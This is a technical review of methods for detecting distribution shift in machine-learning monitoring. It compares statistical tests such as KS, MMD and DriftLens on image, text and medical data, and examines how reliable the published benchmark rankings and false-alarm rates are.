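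The second step looks for weights w, where wᵢ is the frequency of class i in the target divided by its frequency in the source. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its equations need this form.) The right weights satisfy, for every class i,

average over target images of p(i|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x) = frequency of class i in the source

where p(i|x) is the model's probability of class i for image x. Under label shift and with accurate probabilities, the denominator measures how much more common such an image has become. Dividing by it turns an average over the target into an average over the source.

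The procedure correctly identified 85% of the shifts in disease frequency with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified 89% of the scanner or source shifts with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammograms. For shifts that combined both kinds of change, accuracy averaged 85% with 1,000 images, ranging from 75% for one of the chest X-ray collections to 100% for retinal photographs.

The procedure is most vulnerable in the second step, which assumes that only the class frequencies changed. Suppose a new scanner makes every lung look slightly healthier. The model's pneumonia probabilities fall, so the method underestimates how common pneumonia is. After resampling, the outputs may match while the features still differ, and the procedure would report a change in disease frequency that never happened. It can also detect a change in the images without distinguishing a new scanner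 from a new group of patients.

### When an alarm means harm

Kore and colleagues' detectors responded to changes that had little effect on the diagnostic model's average performance. The model's AUC hardly changed in most of their experiments, including during the COVID-19 period. Other overall measures changed by less than three percentage points in the shifts between hospital sites, although scores for individual findings varied more.

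Kore and colleagues argue that such alarms can still be useful because the performance figures may be out of date. Suppose a hospital checks its model each month on 90 men and 10 women, and finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If women become 90% of the patients but the hospital keeps checking the same mix, the measured rate stays at 9% while the true rate rises to about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from its counts.) A shift alarm would alert the hospital that it needs a new sample.

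Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a shift that cannot do harm. Their chest X-ray classifiers reduce each image to a vector h of 1,024 features and compute the outputs as Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. If Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so adding δ to every image's features changes none of the outputs. With 18 outputs and 1,024 features, many such vectors exist. The researchers added one such vector at three strengths in each of two classifiers. With 200 images in each sample, MMD on 64 principal components of the features detected the shift in all six cases, while MMD on the outputs never detected it.

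They also made 30 ordinary alterations to the images, such as blur, noise and lower contrast. Across both classifiers, the feature test detected 97% of these and the output test 52%. Each test had a false-alarm rate of 3% to 7%. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that don't affect the five outputs under study, so the feature test can detect much that is irrelevant to the model's predictions.

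The output test can detect shifts that the feature test misses. In two further networks, Badea and colleagues shifted the features just enough to raise every output by a constant. The output test detected the shift at both of the larger strengths in both networks, while the feature test never did. Those shifts worsened the *Brier score*, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

The signal that best predicts harm depends on how developers measure that harm. Badea and colleagues tried to predict the damage from each kind of alteration using results from the other kinds. The average change in output probabilities predicted the rise in Brier score with a mean error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a baseline that always predicted the average damage. Feature measures did no better than the baseline. For losses in AUC, however, MMD on the features had the lowest error of the nine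 signals, and the average change in probabilities did worse than the baseline.

Real hospital data also show that a detected shift does not always mean a model performs worse. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tests a model that compares tissue images with short text descriptions, using 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the source data. MMD, two other distance measures and a domain classifier all showed large shifts at both hospitals. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. By one of the distance measures, the shift was about twice as large at the hospital where the model improved.

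The outputs did distinguish the two hospitals. At the hospital where the model failed, its tumour probabilities moved towards 0.5, while at the other they stayed better separated. Guan and Zhou therefore recommend tracking the model's confidence alongside the input tests. A two-sample test on the outputs would not be enough, because it can raise the same alarm whether confidence falls or rises.

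## Concept labels, text and pretrained encoders, 2021 to 2026

From 2021 on, researchers tried representations that the 2019 benchmark did not include, to get around the trade-off between classifier outputs and raw data. Some consist of predictions of named properties of an image, such as size or colour. Others are *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for a text or an image before it gives an answer. Most of the evidence comes from small, single studies, and in two of them the choice of reference sample probably caused alarms even without a shift.

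### Testing named concepts

Wijaya and colleagues trained a network to predict several named properties of each image, called concepts, and ran the tests on those predictions. The network is the first half of a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts the concepts and then predicts the class from them alone. As with BBSD, the test can use the predicted probabilities or only the most likely value of each concept.

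Wijaya and colleagues used two collections of computer-generated images. Each dSprites image shows a white square, ellipse or heart of varying size, rotation and position, and the classifier names the shape. Each 3dshapes image shows a coloured object in a room, and the classifier identifies its combination of shape and size, which gives 32 classes. They compared the concept predictions with PCA, SRP, BBSDs and BBSDh on noise, knock-outs and image shifts, using 10 to 10,000 target images and running each setting 100 times. They also included a *concept shift*, which adds or removes images with one value of a concept, such as one size.

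The paper plots the detection rates without listing them, but the plots show clear differences between the methods. When the shift changed the frequency of the shapes in dSprites, concept predictions and BBSD did about equally well, while PCA and SRP failed at the intermediate strength. When the shift changed the size or position of the shapes, concept predictions detected it, BBSDh never did, and BBSDs did only in some settings with large samples. PCA and SRP detected the change in position better than BBSD.

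A rough calculation shows why the concept predictions do well. Removing every image of one of the six sizes doesn't change the frequencies of the three shapes, but it creates a gap of about 0.17 in the predicted probability of that size. With a Bonferroni correction for all 113 of the network's dSprites outputs, a KS test needs only about 300 images in each sample to have a 50% chance of detecting that gap.

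But synthetic images exaggerate this advantage. dSprites includes every combination of size and shape, and the shape classifier was 100% accurate, so a change in size hardly affects its outputs. In photographs, size and background often correlate with the class, so a change in them is more likely to affect the outputs.

On 3dshapes, tests on the most likely values detected several shifts much better than tests on probabilities. Wijaya and colleagues attribute this to classes that look so alike that the probabilities lie near the boundary. For knock-outs, the number of classes may matter more. Removing one of 32 equally common classes produces a KS gap of only 0.031. To detect this removal half the time, the KS test needs about 7,300 images on each side, while the chi-squared test on predicted classes needs about 470.

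The main drawback is the labelling. With five concepts, the 70,000 training images of dSprites require 350,000 labels, compared with 70,000 for the ordinary classifier. The program that draws the images supplies these labels automatically, but people would have to label photographs by hand. Some concepts are also hard to predict. The network got the rotation right in only 52% of dSprites images, probably because a square looks almost the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. On 3dshapes, the concept bottleneck model identified the class in 91% of images and the ordinary classifier in all of them. A developer might therefore prefer to keep the deployed model and run the concept network alongside it.

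In return, the method can explain an alarm. It divides each concept's test statistic by the sum over all concepts and reports the concepts with the largest shares. It correctly ranked size first after a shift in size. But it can only attribute a shift to concepts on its list, so it attributed a shear of the image mainly to rotation, and noise mainly to size and rotation. No one knows how well the method would detect a change in an unlabelled property, because every concept shift in the experiments altered a labelled one.

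### Document embeddings

Text has no fixed set of columns, so every test on documents needs a way to turn them into numbers. TF-IDF gives each document one number per word, which is high if the word is common in that document and rare in others. Doc2Vec gives each document a short list of numbers, learned by training a small network to predict the document's words. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes numbers that also depend on the order and context of the words.

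*Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings* (Feldhans, Wilke and colleagues, 2021) compared tests on two text collections with varying amounts of drift. MMD and the *least-squares density difference* (LSDD), which directly estimates the difference between two densities, did better than KS tests on single dimensions. The tests also worked better on embeddings with fewer dimensions. In the published code, EML4U's *Drift Detector Comparison*, the texts are Amazon film reviews and tweets about the 2020 US election, and the embeddings come from BERT and a bag-of-words model. The code also includes runs without a shift.

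In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, Sodar and Sekseria (2023) paired each of five representations with both KS and MMD. They took 15,000 news articles from AG News, a collection with four topics, and left out all sports articles. They drew test sets of 5,000 articles, with 0% to 100% about sports, and repeated each setting five times. The table gives the average p-values. TF-IDF appears only after compression by latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method similar to PCA.

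| Embedding | KS: no sports | MMD: no sports | KS: 10% sports | MMD: 10% sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with LSA | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec with PCA | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT with PCA | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sodar and Sekseria conclude that BERT is the best embedding and that further dimensionality reduction makes little difference. But the injected shifts were too easy to detect to rank the methods by sensitivity. With these sample sizes, a KS test on each of BERT's 768 dimensions detects a shift if the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.037 at any point in any one dimension. If 10% of the articles are about sports, a dimension that separates 40% of them from everything else produces a gap of 0.04, which is enough.

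The embeddings differ mainly in the runs without sports, where p-values should average about 0.5. With MMD on each version of Doc2Vec, the five p-values averaged 0.08 or less, which would happen about once in 12,000 times if they were independent. The articles are probably not the cause, because BERT gave ordinary p-values. More likely, the problem arose because Sodar and Sekseria fitted TF-IDF and Doc2Vec to the same 15,000 articles that served as the reference, so these embeddings represent the reference articles differently from new ones. BERT was trained on other texts. The 2019 image benchmark avoided this problem by using separate validation images as the source. BERT may therefore have done better here because it was not fitted to the reference articles, rather than because it represents text better.

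KS gave higher p-values than MMD in the runs without sports. Sodar and Sekseria count this in favour of KS, but they had multiplied the KS p-values by the number of dimensions, which raises them whether or not KS is the better test.

In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues included embeddings from newer and larger language models. They changed the mix of texts in three collections (newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews) and measured the change with a clustering-based method. According to a summary by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software and published the work, the larger models' embeddings were generally the most sensitive. Word2Vec, an older method that assigns a fixed list of numbers to each word, did poorly, and TF-IDF and BERT did well in some settings and poorly in others. These results describe sensitivity, while the image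 studies report detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, so they can't be used to rank pairs on the same scale.

### Features from the deployed classifier

A deployed text or image classifier already computes an embedding just before its final layer. In *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024) ran KS, MMD, LSDD and a fourth test on such embeddings from text, image and audio classifiers. They also introduced DriftLens, which compresses the embeddings with PCA, fits a multivariate normal distribution to them, and measures the distance between that distribution and one fitted to the training data. It does this for the whole sample and for each predicted class.

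The table gives the percentage of samples in which a test raised an alarm. Each sample had 500 examples, of which either none or 10% came from the changed data. Each figure is based on 500 samples.

| Data and network | Injected change | KS: 0% | KS: 10% | MMD: 0% | MMD: 10% | DriftLens: 0% | DriftLens: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | New topic | 0 | 21 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
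| 20 Newsgroups, BERT | New topic | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 11 | 92 |
| Biographies, BERT | Gender within occupations | 0 | 70 | 0 | 94 | 3 | 100 |
| MNIST, ViT | New digit | 0 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Intel Image, ViT | New class | 0 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 4 | 100 |
| FairFace, ViT | New ethnic groups | 61 | 77 | 25 | 61 | 0 | 7 |
| Common Voice, Wav2Vec | New accents | 90 | 97 | 86 | 99 | 3 | 17 |

ViT (vision transformer) is a network for images, and Wav2Vec is one for speech. The biographies classifier was trained on texts in which all nurses were women and everyone in the other occupations was a man, and the shift reversed the genders.

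On AG News, MNIST and Intel Image, where neither test raised false alarms, KS detected the new class more often than MMD, but MMD did better on the biographies. Feldhans and colleagues' finding that kernel tests beat KS on embeddings therefore doesn't hold for every change. As with MNIST pixels, KS may do better when a few features change strongly, and MMD when many change slightly.

KS and MMD raised false alarms in most samples from 20 Newsgroups and Common Voice. Both used the classifier's own training data as the reference, and a network's features fit those examples more closely than new ones. Larger samples make the problem worse. On FairFace, MMD's false-alarm rate rose from 25% with 500 images to 85% with 1,000 and 99% with 2,000. DriftLens also compares new data with the training data, but it sets its threshold using 10,000 samples from held-out data, so the usual difference between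 training and new data does not by itself trigger an alarm.

The false-alarm rates of 0% on other datasets are also suspicious, since a test at the 5% level should raise some. Greco and colleagues gave every unshifted sample equal numbers from each class, so the samples varied less than random ones, which makes a standard two-sample test raise too few false alarms. On AG News, MMD missed the shift in all 500 samples when 5% of the articles came from the new topic. DriftLens detected 83% of these shifts, but much of its lead probably comes from a threshold fitted to held-out samples rather than from its distance measure. KS or MMD with a threshold fitted to the same samples would have been a fairer comparison.

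DriftLens had low false-alarm rates but rarely detected new ethnic groups or accents when they made up 10% of the examples. At 20%, with 1,000 examples, it detected 95% of the shifts on FairFace and 85% on Common Voice. The classifiers were trained to predict gender, so their features may retain little about ethnic group or accent.

### Aerial photographs in batches and one at a time

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared tests on small batches with scores for single images. They fine-tuned three networks, pretrained on ordinary photographs, to classify aerial scenes from one collection, then applied them to two other collections, keeping only the shared classes. The accuracy of the smallest network, a ResNet-18, fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections, UCMerced.

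The tests compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 new images with a reference sample, using the features just before the classification layer. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap. On UCMerced, it detected the shift at a high rate even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, had a low detection rate at that size but improved with larger batches. The ranking of the tests also changed with the network and the new image collection.

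The scores for single images separated old from new images only moderately. The best of the six, the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUC of 0.773. It measures how far an image's features lie from the average, allowing for how the features vary together. A threshold that flagged 95% of new images would also have flagged 85% of old ones. Almansour and Tonguz conclude that tests on batches generally detect shift better, while single-image scores respond faster.

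That comparison is uneven, because a batch test uses at least 16 images. Averaging the single-image scores over a batch would also produce a batch test. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.773 means that the average scores of new and old images differ by about 1.06 standard deviations. For the mean of 16 scores, that difference is 4.2 standard errors, which a test at the 5% level would detect more than 99% of the time. With the weakest of the six scores, which has an AUC of 0.713, the test would still detect the shift about 94% of the time.

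The study reports detection rates only for shifted batches, so it gives no false-alarm rate. If the reference images came from the training set, the study's tests could raise the same false alarms that Greco and colleagues found on similar features. Almansour and Tonguz also acknowledge that collections differ in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of any single difference, such as a new camera.

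They used networks of different designs, all trained on labelled images. The best evidence comparing kinds of training under one fixed test is still medical. Roschewitz and colleagues detected changes in patient sex using self-supervised features, but not using the diagnostic model's own features. None of these studies includes CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, or DINO, a family of self-supervised image networks, although both are commonly used for general-purpose image features.

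### Matching the kernel to the size of the change

Analysts usually set the MMD kernel width σ to the median distance between examples, for embeddings as for images. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) argues that σ should instead be close to ε, the radius of the region where the change occurs.

Suppose a monitor checks 200 customer messages, and two ordinary messages are typically a distance of 1 apart. Ten of the messages come from a spam campaign and are nearly identical, about 0.1 apart. The table shows the similarities under the common kernel exp(−distance²/(2σ²)).

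| Kernel width σ | Two spam messages | Two ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median distance) | 0.995 | 0.607 |
| 0.1 (size of the spam cluster) | 0.607 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0 |

In only 45 of the 19,900 pairs of messages are both messages spam. With σ = 1, these pairs are somewhat more similar than the rest, but variation among the other pairs easily hides the difference. With σ = 0.1, they are almost the only pairs with any similarity. With σ = 0.01, even the spam messages count as unrelated to each other, so the test cannot detect them.

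Kaleche arrives at the rule through tests based on *moments*, which are averages of powers and products of the coordinates. The mean has degree 1 and the covariance degree 2. With coordinates scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a moment test that can reliably tell whether a region of radius ε contains a fraction f of the data or none needs a degree of at least

ln(1/f) / (2ε)

For 5% of the data and a radius of 0.1, that is a degree of 15. A small cluster may happen to move the mean, but a test of means and covariances can't reliably detect it. In Kaleche's calculations, a Gaussian bump about as wide as the region was the most efficient probe, and a Gaussian kernel uses the same function. The bound doesn't apply to MMD, so the evidence for the width rule is experimental.

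Kaleche tested the rule on embeddings of newsgroup posts and news articles from two language models, replacing a small fraction of each 200-text sample with a cluster of known radius. Across 26 estimates, the best width, σ, had a median of 1.12 times the radius, and the middle half lay between 1.01 and 1.52 times. Individual values ranged from 0.65 to 4.07 times the radius because the curve often had a second peak near the median distance, and which of the two was higher varied by chance. The rule held for clusters with a radius as small as 8% of the median distance. For smaller clusters, no width was clearly best.

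The choice of σ can determine whether MMD detects a shift. In another experiment, Kaleche altered the embeddings while keeping their mean and covariance exactly the same. With σ at the median distance, MMD barely separated altered from unaltered samples (AUC 0.60). With σ at a quarter of that distance or less, it separated them perfectly.

An analyst seldom knows the radius of a change in advance. Kaleche estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points, but the estimates were 1.6 to 3 times too large, so he halved them. The resulting widths gave an AUC of 0.95 in both settings he tried. In one of these, the best width in the earlier search had reached only 0.83, which suggests that the results vary a lot from sample to sample. Because the estimate uses the shifted data, choosing the width and running the test on the same sample could raise the false-alarm rate unless the threshold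 accounted for that choice. MMDAgg, the multi-kernel test from the 2022 image experiments, avoids this problem by adjusting its thresholds for all the widths it tests.

KS doesn't require choosing a kernel width. Kaleche reduced each text to its Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data and ran a single KS test on those distances. At a 1% false-alarm rate, both this test and MMD with a well-chosen width detected all 200 alterations that preserved the mean and covariance. KS took 0.15 milliseconds per sample and MMD about 1 millisecond. When Kaleche optimised the alteration to evade several simpler statistics as well, the AUC was 0.95 for KS and 1.00 for MMD. These results come from one paper by one independent researcher and cover only text, so the rule still needs testing on image embeddings.

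## How far the image rankings can be trusted

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reran three of the 14 pairs in the 2019 image benchmark: KS on raw pixels, KS on SRP, and MMD. Each pair's overall detection rate differed from the 2019 figure by 0.030 to 0.053 on average. Every overall rate comes from 300 runs, so two repeats of the same experiment would differ by about 0.02 to 0.03 by chance alone. The results therefore agree closely. The difference was 0.007 for both MMD with 1,000 images and KS on raw pixels with 10,000.

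The two largest differences were both for KS on SRP. With 10 images, the new rate was 0.140 lower, possibly because p-values are coarse in very small samples. With 1,000 images, the new rate was 0.137 below the 2019 rate of 0.55. That gap is more than three standard errors, and the Trendyol team could not fully explain it. One possible cause is the random matrix that SRP uses. If each study drew the matrix once and kept it for all 300 runs, a lucky or unlucky draw would shift every run in the same direction, and more runs would not average it out. A smaller source sample could also lower the rate, but it should have lowered the rate for raw pixels too, and those figures matched much better.

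The rerun provides little evidence about how the pairs rank. The three pairs had almost the same detection rate in 2019 (54% or 55% with 1,000 images), and the team did not rerun BBSDs with KS, the best-performing pair overall.

### Two later studies of the winning pair

Other researchers have rerun BBSDs with KS, but on their own shifts. *MAGDiff* used it as the only baseline because it had performed best in the 2019 experiments. The comparison is well controlled because the two methods differ only in representation. Both reduce each image to ten numbers and apply the same KS test and Bonferroni correction.

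MAGDiff uses h, the list of numbers that enters one of the trained classifier's last layers. For each class c, it measures how far an image lies from that class's average training image. Written out, the squared distance is

d_c² = Σₖ aₖ (hₖ − h̄_{c,k})²

where h̄_c is the class average and aₖ is the sum of the squared weights that the layer applies to hₖ. The method is therefore a weighted distance between features, and numbers that the layer uses heavily count for more.

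The table gives detection rates in percent for the fourth of six shift strengths, with half the target images altered.

| Collection and shift | BBSDs: 100 images | BBSDs: 1,000 | MAGDiff: 100 images | MAGDiff: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise | 18 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| MNIST, blur | 0 | 45 | 63 | 100 |
| MNIST, image shift | 16 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 30 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
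| CIFAR-10, blur | 14 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, image shift | 7 | 53 | 16 | 100 |

The pair using BBSDs was the best of the 14 in the 2019 benchmark, but MAGDiff, a different summary of the same classifier, does much better on noise, blur and image shifts. Across all settings and five image collections, MAGDiff detected 41% of shifts with 100 images, compared with 25% for BBSDs. With 1,000 images, the rates were 80% and 59%. BBSDs was slightly ahead on Fashion-MNIST when MAGDiff used the layer closest to the output, and MAGDiff brought no improvement on label shift in early experiments.

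Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and three pretrained networks. Their shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial images and photographs of unfamiliar objects. They reported the AUC for telling shifted samples from unshifted ones, so a test that does no better than chance scores 50%. The table gives the average AUC over all shifts, in percent.

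| Method | ResNet50: 100 images | 1,000 | MobileNetV3: 100 images | 1,000 | ViT-T: 100 images | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on class probabilities (BBSDs) | 89 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| MMD on class probabilities | 73 | 85 | 86 | 90 | 75 | 93 |
| KS on embeddings | 75 | 86 | 72 | 79 | 81 | 84 |
| MMD on embeddings | 83 | 83 | 75 | 82 | 80 | 77 |
| Coverage test | 93 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 95 | 99 |

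BBSDs with KS again beat MMD on the same probabilities. MMD was at a disadvantage because it used only 1,000 source images, while KS used 49,000. But with 100 target images, the extra source images reduce chance variation by only about 5%, and KS still led by 6 to 16 points.

The coverage test, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced, was usually the best method. It sets ten confidence thresholds on source images and raises an alarm if too few target images exceed them. It therefore suits noise, rotation and attacks, which tend to lower the classifier's confidence, but would miss a shift that raised it.

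The embeddings did well on some shifts and failed on others. With ResNet50 and ten photographs of unfamiliar objects, MMD on embeddings had an AUC of 96%, while KS on the probabilities had 62%. With 500 slightly zoomed-out images, KS on the probabilities reached 100%, while both tests on embeddings stayed below 50%. The network computes its probabilities from the embeddings, so the embeddings must also have changed, but the tests didn't detect it. These results use only 15 random splits per setting. If each AUC compares 15 shifted samples with 15 unshifted ones, the AUC of a test that performs at chance has a standard error of about 11 points.

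### What an average over two collections hides

The 2019 rates combine MNIST and CIFAR-10, which can hide large differences between the two datasets. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, for example, the three pairs' detection rates for combined image and label shifts with 1,000 images were 100% on MNIST and about 60% on CIFAR-10. Averaging these would give about 80%, which is not accurate for either dataset.

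Even the 60% detection rate combines results from two shifts, one that leaves only class 0 in the target and one that removes some of class 0. Each shift has 15 runs on CIFAR-10, so 60% means about 18 detections out of 30. If a pair detected the first, very large shift in all 15 runs, it detected the second in about three.

MMD detected knock-outs in nine of 15 runs on MNIST (60%) and four of 15 on CIFAR-10 (27%). This is weak evidence of a real difference, because a gap at least this wide would occur about 14% of the time if the runs were independent and the true rates equal. For adversarial images on CIFAR-10, both KS pairs detected nothing and MMD detected the shift in one run of 15 (7%). A test that could not detect the attack would still raise at least one false alarm in 15 runs more than half the time, and zero detections in 15 runs are compatible with a true detection rate of up to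 about 20%.

The team's faster approximation of MMD, which uses random features, has reported rates of 98% for combined shifts on MNIST and 15% for adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Neither rate is possible with 30 or 15 runs, so either the approximation had a different number of runs from the other pairs or the percentages combine several settings.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

If a rate p comes from N independent runs, its standard error is

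√(p(1 − p)/N)

Each rate for a single shift in 2019 comes from 30 runs, so a rate of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Two such rates must differ by about 25 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The overall rates come from 300 runs, so their standard error is at most 3 points.

| Comparison of overall rates | Images | Rates (%) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
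| BBSDs with KS and domain classifier | 100 | 47 and 21 | 7.0 |
| BBSDs with KS and BBSDs with MMD | 1,000 | 70 and 50 | 5.1 |
| BBSDs with KS and UAE with MMD | 1,000 | 70 and 61 | 2.3 |
| Learned raw-pixel test and BBSDs with KS | 10,000 | 87 and 79 | 2.6 |
| BBSDs with KS and UAE with KS | 10,000 | 79 and 77 | 0.6 |

The first two gaps are far too wide to be due to chance, but the last could easily be. For the other two, the formula somewhat overstates the standard error because it assumes that every run is equally likely to succeed. A pair detects some shifts almost every time and others almost never, and such shifts add little random variation. When the standard error is calculated from the rates for each shift, the lead of BBSDs with KS over UAE with MMD is about 3.0 standard errors.

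The runs are not independent, because the five splits reuse the same images and trained networks. Two target samples of 1,000 images share about 5% of their images on average, and two samples of 10,000 share half. Formulas based on the number of runs can't estimate how much the result would change with another classifier. The ImageNet study gives a rough idea, since KS on class probabilities with 200 images had an average AUC of 95% with one network and 88% with another. On retinal photographs, too, whether the domain classifier beat MMD-D depended on the network. *MAGDiff* drew 1,500 samples for each setting, which reduces the standard error to at most 1.3 points, but those samples also share a trained network.

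Small gaps with 50 or 100 images are also unreliable because the 2019 tables are sometimes inconsistent. For UAE with MMD at 50 images, the overall rate is 40%, but the ten per-shift rates average 33%.

The results for individual shifts are much less certain than the overall ranking. Of the ten gaps between BBSDs with KS and UAE with MMD at 1,000 images, only the gap for adversarial images (83% against 40%) is clearly larger than chance would explain. UAE's lead on large noise, 100% to 87%, is a difference of four runs, but UAE was ahead at every sample size up to 1,000, so the direction is probably right.

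That adversarial gap accounts for half of BBSDs' overall lead at 1,000 images. Without adversarial images, the two averages are 69% and 64%, and the difference shrinks to 1.6 standard errors. The attack may have targeted the classifier whose outputs BBSDs tests. If so, that half of the lead is weak evidence that BBSDs is better at detecting shifts not designed to fool the classifier.

The evidence that class probabilities fail on small noise is much stronger. Kübler and colleagues found that, with 1,000 images, the learned test detected small noise in 18 more runs out of 30 on raw pixels than on classifier outputs.

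### The mix of shifts decides the order

The overall score is the plain average of ten shifts, three of which are noise. A hospital that expects new patient groups, or a factory whose cameras become noisy, would need different weights. Suppose one pair leads by A on all shifts other than noise, and a rival leads by B on noise. If noise makes up a share w of the shifts that a monitor will face, the first pair's overall lead is (1 − w)A − wB. The order reverses when w exceeds

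A / (A + B)

With 1,000 images, BBSDs with KS detects 40% of the noise shifts and 83% of the others, on average, while UAE with MMD detects 46% and 68%. UAE therefore leads by 5.7 percentage points on noise and trails by 14.7 points on the other shifts, so it detects more overall only if noise makes up more than about 72% of the mix. This threshold is uncertain because UAE's lead on noise is only about one standard error. If the true lead is zero, UAE would not detect more overall at any proportion of noise.

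The comparison with the learned raw-pixel test is much more sensitive. Some of that test's published row labels are probably wrong, so the calculation uses only its overall rate, O, and its noise rate, N. The average for the other seven shifts is then (10·O − 3·N)/7.

| Rival to BBSDs with KS | Images | BBSDs' lead on other shifts | Rival's lead on noise | Noise share at which the order reverses |
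|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE with MMD | 1,000 | 15 points | 6 points | 72% |
| Learned raw-pixel test | 1,000 | 19 points | 35 points | 35% |
| Learned raw-pixel test | 10,000 | 5 points | 39 points | 12% |

Noise shifts make up 30% of the benchmark. At 10,000 images, the order reverses at 12%, so the raw-pixel test scores higher overall. BBSDs would have scored higher if only one of the ten shifts had been noise. The 12% threshold is sensitive to rounding and small inconsistencies in the figures. The ten rates for BBSDs average 80%, but the published overall figure is 79%, and using 80% raises the threshold to about 15%. At 1,000 images, the overall scores are close (70% and 67%) because the threshold is 35%, just above the benchmark's share of noise shifts.

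The ranking depends on the strength of the noise as well as its share. With 10,000 images, both methods detected large noise in every run, so the raw-pixel test's advantage comes entirely from small and medium noise. If all the noise were large, BBSDs would keep its lead at any noise share below 100%.

Averaging over δ can hide differences in the same way. At 10,000 images, the raw-pixel test leads by 14 points when all target images are altered, by 9 when 50% are, and by only 2 (68% against 66%) when 10% are. With 100 images and δ = 10%, BBSDs with KS detects 25% of shifts and UAE with MMD detects 26%, although BBSDs leads overall at that sample size. The 2019 averages therefore give little reason to choose one of these two pairs over the other for a monitor that must detect rare changes early.

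### A loose threshold can look like sensitivity

Detection rates are comparable only if the tests raise false alarms equally often. Suppose a test statistic follows a normal distribution, and a shift moves its mean by 1.645 standard deviations. The table shows how the detection rate changes with the threshold when the statistic and data stay the same.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
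| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% |

The sliced Wasserstein distance had an extreme false-alarm rate. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* flagged a shift whenever the distance exceeded 0.05, which produced false alarms in 50% to 100% of 60 image comparisons without a shift, depending on the sample size. A fixed cut-off cannot keep the false-alarm rate constant, because chance differences shrink as samples grow. Random-feature MMD, which gets its p-values by shuffling the data, had a false-alarm rate compatible with 5% at every sample size. On the e-commerce table, too, column-wise KS appeared to detect every shift only because it flagged every block.

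Sixty runs are enough to detect a false-alarm rate of 50% but too few to reliably detect one of 10%. The team accepted a test if the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate contained 5%, which allows up to six alarms in 60 runs. A test with a true rate of 10% would pass about six times in ten. For random-feature MMD, the shuffling is stronger evidence than these runs, because it controls the false-alarm rate whenever the images are independent draws.

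The other image studies give even less direct evidence. Rabanser and colleagues plot p-values for shuffled versions of four collections but do not tabulate false-alarm rates, and five splits per collection are too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 20% rate. Kübler and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for MNIST or CIFAR-10, but their test also relies on shuffling, so a large excess of false alarms is unlikely.

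A test can also be too strict, which makes its representation look less sensitive than it is. In *MAGDiff*, BBSDs with KS never detected the faintest blur on MNIST in 1,500 draws of 100 images. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% should have rejected about 75 times even if the blur had no effect. The true rate for BBSDs with KS on MNIST must therefore have been far lower, perhaps because a confident classifier gives many images identical probabilities after rounding. The test on the MAGDiff representation rejected in 3.7% of draws with the same blur, so part of MAGDiff's lead on MNIST probably comes from a less strict test. On CIFAR-10, BBSDs rejected in roughly 2% to 4% of draws when the shift was too faint to matter, so strictness explains much less of MAGDiff's lead there.

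The 2019 ranking has the same imbalance. The Bonferroni correction can push the false-alarm rate of the KS pairs below 5%, while shuffling keeps MMD's close to 5%. BBSDs with KS therefore ranked first despite a probable disadvantage, and the KS tests on raw pixels may be better than their detection rates indicate. An AUC like that of Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoids the problem because it does not depend on a threshold, but it also counts detections at false-alarm rates that no monitoring team would accept. The fairest comparison sets each test's threshold on unshifted data to give all of them the same false-alarm rate, then measures detection on fresh samples.

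### What a comparison should report

Readers need the following information before they can apply a ranking to their own data:

- **Separate rates.** The detection rate for each collection, shift, strength and value of δ, so that readers can apply their own weights.
- **Runs and what they share.** The number of runs behind each rate, and how many different splits, trained networks and random projections they used.
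- **False alarms.** The measured rate for every pair at every sample size. With 400 independent unshifted runs, the standard error at a rate of 5% is about one percentage point.
- **All the data each method used.** The size of both samples, the examples that a learned test used for training, and any labelled images behind the representation.
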